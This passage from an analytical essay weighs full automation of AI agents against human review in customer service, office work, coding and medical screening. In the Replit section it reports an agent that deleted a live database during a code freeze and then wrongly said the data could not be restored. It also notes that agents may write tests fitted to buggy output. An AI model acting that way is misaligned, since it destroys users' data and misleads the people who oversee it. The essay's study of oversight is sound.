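- Reviewers' catch rate on planted errors falls below the level the shop assumed when it widened the agent's autonomy.

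The shop also needs a workable way to reduce the agent's autonomy. If every refund required approval again, the shop would need reviewers whom it may have moved to other work. A more realistic plan is to decide beforehand which refunds can continue under a lower cap, which can wait, and who will handle the rest. Otherwise a manager may ignore a warning because acting on it would leave hundreds of customers waiting.

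One named person should be responsible for these decisions. She should be able to reduce the agent's autonomy immediately, without asking permission, but need a colleague's agreement to increase it. Her bonus shouldn't depend on how much labour the agent saves. She can't do all the supervising herself, though. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) examined oversight in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council, it concluded that people need to know the system's limits, see its actions, have real control and intervene in time, and that the individual user shouldn't be solely responsible for this. The shop has to provide the records, working hours and authority that supervision requires.

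Reviewers also need regular practice, both because unused skills can fade and because alertness can. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but alertness after a failure may disappear very quickly. Participants also fixed more hidden faults after seeing their first-round results (18 of 35, up from 10 of 36), although some of that improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks.

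A few planted errors every week, with prompt feedback, therefore seem more useful than an annual training day. Reviewers should also handle some refunds entirely without the agent. Once a quarter, the shop could switch the agent off for a quiet morning and have staff run the queue by hand. This would reveal missing passwords and forgotten procedures before the shop has to withdraw the agent for real.

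## Routine work: customer service, office tasks and coding

People often recommend full automation for repetitive, low-risk work. Customer service seems to fit, and several companies have published results from automating it.

Airbnb (2026) reports that its AI assistant resolved over 40% of the issues guests brought to it in the first quarter of 2026 without a human agent, up from about a third in the previous quarter. The share rose to nearly 45% in the second quarter, according to the trade news site Customer Experience Dive. The assistant has also improved satisfaction scores, according to Fortune (2026). But more than half of the issues still needed a person or went unresolved.

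A resolution rate can overstate how well an AI agent performs, because customers who give up in frustration before reaching a human agent can be counted as resolved. Counting how many customers come back with the same problem helps correct for this.

Gains can also be hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was compared with. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, 2026) describes five deployments at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. For questions about card delivery, the share of customers who solved their problem without staff was 29 percentage points higher than with earlier versions of the agent. For most uses, customer satisfaction was within a few points of that for expert human agents.

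In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts judged whether a support agent's replies and actions met customers' needs. They found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% in the control group. In a separate check of 722 conversation segments, 0.7% contained a critical error, well below the 5% limit for accepting the agent. At that rate, 10,000 segments would still contain about 70 critical errors, so whether the work is low-risk depends on how those errors affect customers.

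### Klarna's partial retreat

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, made some of the boldest claims about automated customer service. *Klarna*, a promotional page by OpenAI, which supplied the model, reports that the company's AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month in 2024. That was two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats and the work of 700 full-time agents. The page also reports that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and that they were as satisfied as they were with human agents.

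An assistant that matches human agents on customer satisfaction is less impressive if it gets the easier requests. Someone who wants to change a payment date will probably leave happier than someone disputing a debt, whoever helps them. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar requests to human agents or the assistant.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, resulting in "lower quality", as Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna began hiring freelance customer service agents and promised that customers could always reach a person. But it kept the assistant and its policy of not replacing most employees who left. Siemiatkowski later described an "always human" initiative in which employees spend more time on difficult problems and complaints, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid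 AI Adoption*.

By November 2025, Klarna said its assistant was doing the work of 853 customer service agents and had saved the company $60 million. Customer Experience Dive (2025) quotes Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who said that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off staff with valuable knowledge of the company. Klarna maintained that customer satisfaction hadn't dropped.

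Both accounts could be true. Suppose that 90% of customers have simple requests and 10% have difficult problems. If the first group's average rating rises from 4.2 to 4.3 and the second group's falls from 4.0 to 3.1, the overall average stays at 4.18, even though customers with difficult problems are much less happy.

The savings are also hard to verify. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that Klarna's customer service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, but that period began before Klarna introduced the assistant. Total spending has kept rising. Klarna (2026) reports spending $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier, while revenue grew by 27%. These figures are consistent with a large saving, but they don't show what Klarna would have spent without the assistant.

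Klarna is still giving AI more routine work. On 17 November 2026, it opened a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns to a small group of users (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*, 2026). Its experience therefore supports dividing requests between AI and people more than it supports keeping AI out of customer service.

### A routine answer that cost Air Canada money

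Answering a question isn't always safer than issuing a refund, even though the agent doesn't change anything when it answers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an example.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy page, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week, but Air Canada wouldn't refund the difference.

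Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also found that the customer, Moffatt, didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

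Moffatt won because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, so the ruling doesn't make companies liable for every mistake an AI makes. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. A company that had tested its agent's answers and kept the results would have some evidence of care, though it might still lose.

A satisfaction survey at the end of the chat probably wouldn't have revealed the error, since Moffatt had just received a clear and welcome answer. If 500 customers relied on the same answer and each lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would exceed 325,000 Canadian dollars. Companies should therefore treat an agent's promise about money as they would a payment. When customers ask questions that could lead to such a promise, the agent could show the approved policy text instead of writing its own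 version.

### Invoices, claims and other office tasks

Evidence about office tasks is thinner. Finance and customer service each made up no more than a few percent of the agents' tool calls in Anthropic's sample, according to The Decoder. Office use seems to be growing, though. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that the share spent on writing documents or analysing data doubled from about 10% to 20% between October 2025 and April 2026.

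*LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pilot at a British utility company in which agents sorted customers' emails, looked up information and drafted first replies. Three people assessed the system on 24 real emails. The paper concludes that the system could improve efficiency and consistency, although the quality of replies varied. Even 24 flawless replies would show only that the error rate was below about 12%, so a pilot of this size can't justify sending replies without review.

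A company considering an agent to process invoices or insurance claims needs to know what share of documents the agent completes without a person, and how many of those it gets wrong. Both figures have to come from the same trial with the same settings, because if the agent completes more documents alone, the additional ones will probably be harder and the error rate will rise.

An accuracy figure also depends on what counts as an error. Suppose a supplier advertises 99% accuracy, meaning that the agent reads each field on an invoice correctly 99% of the time. If each invoice has ten fields and the errors are independent, a company that lets the agent process 8,000 invoices unsupervised would expect about 765 to have at least one mistake.

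Many of those mistakes might be harmless, such as a misspelt street name. A wrong amount is more serious, but ordinary software can compare the invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, compare the bank account with the one on file, and send any mismatch to a person. Because these checks don't depend on the agent, invoices are better suited to full automation than complaint letters, for which no second record contains the right answer.

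### Code that anyone can restore

Formatting code, which means tidying its spacing and layout, is among the safest tasks to give an agent. If the agent breaks something, automated tests that compare the program's results with the expected ones will probably fail within minutes. Programmers can then restore the earlier version with almost no effort, because they keep code under version control, a system that records each change.

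Developers are also relatively willing to hand over writing the tests, but mistakes there are harder to see. Suppose the shop's software wrongly applies a discount twice. An agent might write a test that expects the doubly discounted price, because that is what the program currently produces. The test passes while the bug is there and fails when somebody fixes it. Programmers can look for weak tests by breaking the code in many small ways and counting how many of the faults the tests catch, much like planting errors to check a human reviewer.

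People may not use tests to verify an agent's work even when tests are available. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if an AI model judged that the user had achieved the goal and the record contained strong evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes. Only 28% to 33% of sessions met this standard when the user had at least intermediate expertise in the task, and 15% did when the user was a novice. The model judged most of the other sessions at least partly successful, but without the same standard of proof.

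Coding agents are also doing more work outside the code. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% over the same seven months. Restoring an old version of a program doesn't reverse effects outside the code, such as a sent email or a deleted customer record.

### The Replit database deletion

The database deletion that Ghanem recounts happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent.

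The agent could change live data because the app used one database for both development and real records. Lemkin's team hadn't realised this, according to SaaStr. They had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to respect the freeze. After some database queries returned no results, the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he recovered the data manually, Fortune (2025) reports. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, since the agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, which could explain the false answer without any intent to deceive.

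Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation (NDTV, 2025). Replit separated development data from live data, which limited the agent to the development database by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as initially in beta. Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation.

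Replit's new planning mode is a weaker protection than separate databases, and SaaStr doubts that it would enforce a freeze. The improved restore tools help only after the damage, and users need to know what they cover. According to Replit's documentation, an ordinary rollback doesn't restore the live database, which has a separate procedure, so someone who used only the rollback would recover the old code but not the customer records.

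### A queue of 10,000 requests

Suppose the online shop receives 10,000 customer requests in a month. It wants to fully automate the routine ones and send the exceptions to people. The figures below are invented, except for the routing accuracy, which roughly follows a published result.

- 8,000 requests are routine, such as "where is my parcel?", and take an employee five minutes each. Employees get 2% of them wrong.
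- 2,000 are exceptions, such as a disputed refund with conflicting records, and take 20 minutes each. Employees get 5% of them wrong.
- The agent gets 1% of routine requests wrong, but 40% of exceptions.
- Staff audit 400 of the agent's cases a month, at four minutes each.

Software has to decide which requests need a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that sorts customers' cases in a regulated business and hands some to people. More than 90% of the cases that needed a person reached one (recall), and more than 90% of the cases sent to people needed one (precision).

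With both at 90%, the shop's staff receive 1,800 exceptions and 200 routine requests. The agent handles the other 7,800 routine requests, plus 200 exceptions that it should have handed over.

| | People handle everything | Agent and people |
|---|---|---|
| Requests people handle | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours handling requests | 1,333 | 617 |
| Hours auditing | 0 | 27 |
| Errors on routine requests | 160 | 82 |
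| Errors on exceptions | 100 | 170 |
| Total errors | 260 | 252 |

The shop automates 80% of its requests but saves only 52% of the hours (690 of 1,333), because the remaining requests take longer. The total number of errors hardly changes, but customers with difficult requests now experience more of them and customers with simple requests fewer. The 200 misrouted exceptions are only 2.5% of the agent's cases but cause 80 of its 158 errors. The audit covers one in twenty of the agent's cases, so it would find only about eight of the 158 errors.

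At $30 an hour, the saved time is worth $20,700. If an error costs $30 on a routine request and $200 on an exception, the new mix of errors costs the shop about $11,700 more than the old one. That leaves a gain of about $9,000 before paying for the agent.

The shop could do better by handing more cases to people. Suppose a more cautious setting catches 95% of exceptions but hands over 500 more routine requests. This adds 75 hours of work, which costs $2,250, but prevents 35 errors on exceptions, which saves $7,000. Handing over too many requests costs less here than handing over too few.

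#### What the remaining staff are left with

Exceptions have risen from 20% to 90% of the employees' cases, and the average case now takes 18.5 minutes instead of eight. An employee who could finish 60 cases in an eight-hour day can now finish about 26. If her manager keeps the old target, she will have to rush the cases that most need her attention.

Her results will look worse even if she works as well as before. The staff's overall error rate rises from 2.6% to 4.7% only because the easy cases are gone. The shop should compare her results on exceptions with earlier results on exceptions, not with the old average.

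Her work might also actually get worse, since she no longer gets easy cases as a break between angry customers and complicated disputes. If the staff's error rate on exceptions rose from 5% to 8%, they would make 54 more mistakes a month, bringing the total to 306, which is more than when people handled everything.

Paying workers per case can add to the pressure. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes customer service at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, where remote gig workers earned piece rates. If the shop paid a fixed amount per case, the change in its queue would cut workers' hourly earnings by more than half. Paying by the hour, or paying more for exceptions, would avoid this.

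The shop also has to train new employees, who used to learn the products and policies from simple requests. It could send trainees 300 routine requests a month, which would take about 25 hours at an experienced employee's pace. That would reduce the saving slightly, but the shop will eventually need to replace the people who can handle exceptions.

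## Medical diagnosis

A wrong refund costs the shop $60, but a missed cancer can cost someone her life. It is therefore tempting to rule out full automation for medical diagnosis altogether. But caring for a patient involves several tasks, which differ as much as the shop's do:

- Ruling out disease on a standard image. A woman without symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and somebody has to decide whether it is normal. Nearly all are.
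- Finding disease. Somebody has to spot a tumour in an image, or a growth in the bowel, and tell it apart from harmless things that look similar.
- Open-ended diagnosis. A patient is tired and losing weight, and a doctor has to work out what to ask, what to test and what the answers mean.
- Treatment. Somebody has to choose a drug or an operation, or decide whether to continue the present treatment.

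Ruling out disease may be the easiest of these tasks to automate, but its errors are among the hardest to notice. If an AI system reports a tumour that isn't there, the patient has more tests, which usually show that nothing is wrong. But if it misses a tumour and no doctor reads the image, nobody looks again until the next screening or until the patient finds a lump.

Doctors also miss cancers. Interval cancers are those that appear between a clear screening and the next one, and the oncology news site ecancer cites estimates that doctors could have spotted 20% to 30% of them at the previous mammogram. A fair test of automation compares its misses with those of doctors.

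### Breast screening with AI and radiologists

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) read every mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

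*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers in the trial's final results, published in January 2026. The figures for cancers found and workload come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
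|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI support didn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just under the 20% limit, so the trial met its aim, but the result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

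MASAI is strong evidence that AI can safely replace one of the two radiologists for most women. At least one radiologist still read every image, so the trial didn't test full automation. Keeping one reader per image also means the number of readings can fall by at most half, and MASAI's 44% reduction is already close to that. Reducing it much further would require leaving some images unread by any radiologist.

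The results may also not carry over to another AI system or country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review of studies published up to 2025, reports that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown an increase in cancers found. It concludes that the evidence for AI as an autonomous replacement for radiologists "has not been produced". The review predates MASAI's interval-cancer results, but they don't change that conclusion. Another major trial, announced in Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026), may provide more evidence on AI in screening.

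#### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM is larger than MASAI, but it wasn't randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use software from the Berlin company Vara.

The software tagged the examinations it classified as clearly normal, 56.7% of the total. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. When a radiologist had judged one of these to be normal, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. She had already formed her own opinion by then, which should limit automation bias.

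After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI, they also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The safety net led directly to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women in the AI group.

The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in Vara's software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left the harder cases in the comparison group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis. Their checks suggest that the new method corrected the problem, but random assignment would have avoided it. Vara funded the study, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, and the company's chief technology officer is a co-author.

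More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some of these would become dangerous, so it isn't clear how many of the extra diagnoses helped patients.

AI has also helped doctors find disease during colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which real-time AI raised the share of examinations that found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by finding more small growths. The doctor still decides what to remove. (Whether doctors get worse at spotting growths without the AI is a separate question, on which the Polish and Norwegian studies disagree.)

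The same review includes a warning about systems that nobody has tested locally. When outside researchers tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### Systems that report without a doctor

Full automation reached medical imaging in 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a test for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. No specialist has to read the photographs, because the software analyses them and recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or a return visit in a year.

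*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the pivotal trial of 900 people with diabetes, the software identified 87.2% of those with the disease it tests for and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. If a clinic tested 1,000 people and 100 of them had the disease, the software would refer 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also refer 84 people who don't have the disease, so about half of the referrals would be unnecessary.

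Thirteen missed cases are less alarming than they would be if patients were tested only once, because the disease usually develops slowly and patients repeat the test every year. A false alarm leads to a visit to a specialist, who examines the eyes properly. The software also has a single task, and it can return no result if the photographs are too poor.

Chest X-rays are harder, because one image can show many different diseases. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial system for this purpose on past X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. The system correctly flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images. At that sensitivity, it also flagged most of the normal ones, and could have cleared only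 120 patients (7.8%). Full automation may therefore save little work for a hospital that accepts very few missed abnormalities.

#### Vara's certification for mammograms

In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads all the remaining examinations. The certification covers only organised screening, so it excludes women who already have symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*).

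The certificate is a CE mark under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which classifies devices by risk. Vara's software is in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. For devices in this class, an independent certification body assesses the manufacturer's evidence and quality controls. The CE mark lets Vara sell the software across the EU but doesn't oblige any screening programme to use it.

The company's press release, *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (VI Partners, 2026), names PRAIM as an important part of the evidence. But radiologists read every image in PRAIM, including those the AI tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues tested automation only afterwards, by recalculating the results as if nobody had read the tagged images. The recalculation helps show which cancers the AI would have missed, but it can't show how radiologists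 would behave if they saw only the harder cases, or how women would respond.

Vara also updated the AI models three times during the study, and updates can change the results considerably. In a Norwegian comparison of two versions of the AI system used in MASAI, the older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%.

Vara credits the certification mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks the X-ray equipment, the software's daily output, and the rates of cancers found and women recalled at each site. If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read everything. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why such monitoring is needed. Researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 British sites, without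 letting it affect patients' care, and had to reset its thresholds because the images differed too much from the earlier test data.

Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems. ATMON covers a site as a whole. Nobody sees an individual woman's images, so nobody can override her report before she receives it. Whether this satisfies the Act will matter from August 2028, when its duties for AI in medical devices are due to start.

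At the announcement, Vara said it didn't expect programmes to adopt autonomous reporting straight away and that national guidelines would have to allow it. Screening programmes already use AI alongside radiologists, including in Hungary and the Danish capital region, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

### A screening round of 100,000 women

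PRAIM's published figures allow an estimate of what a programme would gain and lose by leaving the clearly normal images unread. Across the whole study, the AI tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds reading each of these and 67 seconds on any other.

For 100,000 women, with two readers for each examination:

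*images cleared without a reader = 100,000 × 56.7% ≈ 56,700*

*hours saved = 56,700 × 2 × 39 seconds ≈ 1,230*

*cancers missed = 100,000 × 45 / 461,818 ≈ 10*

| Per 100,000 women | Two radiologists read everything | Nobody reads the images tagged as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100,000 | 43,300 |
| Reading hours | 2,840 | 1,610 |
| Recalls from the images tagged as normal | 664 | 0 |
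| Cancers found in the images tagged as normal | 10 | 0 |

The programme would clear 57% of images but save only 43% of reading hours, because the remaining images take longer to read. It would also spare about 650 women a false-alarm recall. The estimate of hours saved is rough, since Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times without the AI. If radiologists take longer over a normal image when it has no tag, the true saving is larger.

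The estimate of missed cancers rests on only 45 cases, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 7 to 13 per 100,000 women. It may also be too low. Among images tagged as normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the group where at least one radiologist used Vara's software, and 23 in the comparison group. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, or the groups may have differed because radiologists chose which software to use. At the comparison group's rate, leaving the tagged images unread would miss about 13 cancers per 100,000 women.

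These figures don't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Including them is unnecessary because automation doesn't make things worse for a woman whose cancer the radiologists would have missed anyway.

#### Which comparison to use

In most programmes, two radiologists read the images without AI. In PRAIM's adjusted figures, this finds about 570 cancers per 100,000 women. With Vara's software, the figure is about 665, even if nobody reads the images tagged as normal. By this comparison, automation finds about 95 more cancers overall than current practice.

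That is true but misleading, because the software does two separate things. Its safety net helps radiologists find more cancers, while clearing images saves time but misses a few cancers. A programme could adopt the safety net and still read every image, and so find both the extra cancers and the ten that clearing would miss. To decide whether to stop reading the clearly normal images, it should weigh those ten cancers against the 1,230 hours and the 650 false alarms.

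Reading the tagged images takes about 123 hours for each cancer found. At a hypothetical €150 an hour, that is about €18,500 per cancer, before counting the cost and worry of 65 false alarms. This doesn't seem an outrageous price for finding a cancer early, so a programme with plenty of radiologists could reasonably keep reading every image. Alternatively, one radiologist instead of two could read the tagged images, which would save about 615 hours and still catch some of the ten cancers.

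The choice also depends on where the programme sets the AI's threshold. In PRAIM, Vara's tag covered a little over half of the examinations and 1.6% of the cancers that screening found. Clearing every examination that the newer AI system in the Norwegian comparison scored below 10 would leave far more images unread, but those images would contain 6.5% of the cancers that radiologists found. Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* describes a French simulation in which AI rated 76.6% of examinations as low risk. The researchers proposed dropping only the second reading for that group, and still warned of a small risk of missed cancers.

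#### Noticing when the AI gets worse

Radiologists found a cancer in about one in 5,800 images tagged as normal. Staff would have to read about 17,500 cleared images to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed cancer, which would take one reader about 190 hours. Auditing a few hundred cases a month works well for refunds, but it would rarely find a missed cancer.

The number of cancers found at each site wouldn't reveal much either. If a new X-ray machine caused the AI to miss 30 cancers per 100,000 women instead of 10, a site that screens 40,000 women would find about eight fewer cancers out of roughly 265, which is less than the ordinary variation from one period to the next.

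Interval cancers are the definitive evidence, but they take up to two years to appear, so monitoring has to rely on faster, indirect signals, which won't detect every problem. If the share of images tagged as normal jumped from 57% to 70% after a site replaced its equipment, staff would know within days that something had changed. A programme could also add past images of known cancers to the queue and check that the AI flags them, much as the shop plants wrong refunds.

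### Open-ended diagnosis

Most diagnosis doesn't start with a standard image. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. Language models are the obvious candidates to help reduce these errors, since they can take any combination of symptoms as input.

AI models have done very well on written cases. In one randomised trial that the review describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, and that model is now several generations old. The more recent trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI helped doctors, but that they still did no better than the AI alone.

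In such trials, however, somebody has already examined the patient, ordered the right tests and written down what matters. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic task, based on 304 difficult published cases. The doctor or AI starts with a short description of the case and has to request each further fact or test. Microsoft's system diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly, while experienced doctors averaged 20%.

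The gap probably overstates the AI's advantage. The doctors couldn't look anything up or consult a colleague, and they were generalists facing cases that a medical journal had selected for their difficulty. Every case also had a diagnosis, whereas many patients in a clinic have something minor that passes without one. An AI that looks for rare diseases in all of them could harm them with unnecessary tests.

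A model's diagnosis also depends on how well patients describe their symptoms. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Some of those using the models left out important details, and some received good suggestions but didn't act on them.

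The models in that experiment are no longer current, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But before giving an AI the whole task, a company or health service would have to test it with patients who forget things, misunderstand questions and mention serious symptoms, such as chest pain, last.

The most encouraging evidence from ordinary clinics is for AI that checks a clinician's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, based on an OpenAI model, that ran in the background and alerted them when it detected a possible mistake. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study, in which OpenAI took part, did not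 show that patients recovered better.

As with PRAIM's safety net, a person decides first and the AI alerts them only if it disagrees. For open-ended diagnosis, that seems a much better use of AI than an approval queue, in which the doctor sees the AI's answer before forming her own. The doctors in Pakistan who were misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's answers were in a position closer to the approval queue.

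### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Some parts of treatment are also routine. A patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for years needs a new prescription every few months, and a doctor often renews it after only a brief look. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews such prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state's AI office can relax certain rules for companies that want to test a new service under agreed conditions.

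The pilot's limits are consistent with grading tasks by risk. The AI may renew prescriptions but not start new ones. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes addictive painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. The AI asks patients about their health and refers them to a doctor if it is unsure.

Doctors check the first 250 renewals in a class of medicine before each one goes to the pharmacy. After that, the AI can renew medicines in that class by itself. Like the shop's plan, this widens autonomy in stages, with a separate test for each class of medicine.

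By the 3/*n* rule, 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals could include 120 mistakes.

Doctronic supported its application with a comparison in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, where the hard part is noticing what has changed since the last renewal. A patient may have become pregnant, started another drug that interacts with this one, or missed a blood test that would have shown kidney damage. An AI that relies on the patient's answers can miss all of these, and so can a doctor who renews the prescription after only a quick look.

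Doing nothing is also riskier than it looks, because a patient who can't get a renewal in time may stop taking a drug that prevents strokes. If the AI makes an error, a pharmacist may still catch it before the patient takes the first tablet. Utah could measure how well this works by counting how many of the AI's errors pharmacists catch and how many patients go without their medicine.

### Liability and patients' trust

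When a doctor misses a tumour, it is fairly clear who is responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that AI spreads responsibility across the developer, the hospital and the system's users. Requiring a doctor to approve every result does not necessarily solve this, because it can make her answerable for errors she had no realistic chance of noticing. If she has 39 seconds for an image that the AI has already tagged as normal, her approval is weak evidence that the result is safe.

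When diagnosis is fully automated, no clinician makes the decision, so somebody else has to accept responsibility for it. The company behind IDx-DR has taken on liability for its software's diagnoses, and Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that covers its AI. A revised EU product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats AI and other software as products, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent.

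A woman whose cancer was missed would still have to prove that the software was defective, and the missed cancer alone wouldn't prove it. A system that misses ten cancers in 100,000 women may be performing as certified, just as a competent radiologist can miss a faint tumour. Before a screening programme lets software clear images without a doctor, it should therefore decide who will compensate a woman whose cancer was visible, who will tell her that no doctor looked at her images, and whether to keep them so that an expert can check them.

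Many patients don't want AI to read their images alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ongena, Yakar and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than three-quarters of the Dutch women surveyed didn't support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. Opinions may have changed since then, and people's survey answers can differ from what they do when invited for screening.

Even so, a small loss of trust could lead to more missed cancers than the AI's errors do. Screening finds about six cancers per 1,000 women. If 1,600 out of 100,000 women stayed away from screening because no doctor would look at their images, the programme would miss as many cancers as the AI does when it clears images alone. A programme could reduce this risk by letting women ask for a radiologist. If 5% of them did, it would lose only about 60 of the 1,230 hours saved.

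### When the alternative is a long wait

So far, the comparison has been between AI and an available doctor, but often no doctor is available. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes in the United States to either an autonomous AI eye test during a clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group.

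A test with 87.2% sensitivity can therefore find more disease than a perfect examination if it reaches more patients. It would find about 87% of cases if everyone took it, while a perfect examination that reached 22% of patients would find about 22%. Much of the benefit came from testing patients during the same visit, though, so a camera in the clinic and a specialist reading the photographs remotely might have achieved something similar, if enough specialists were available.

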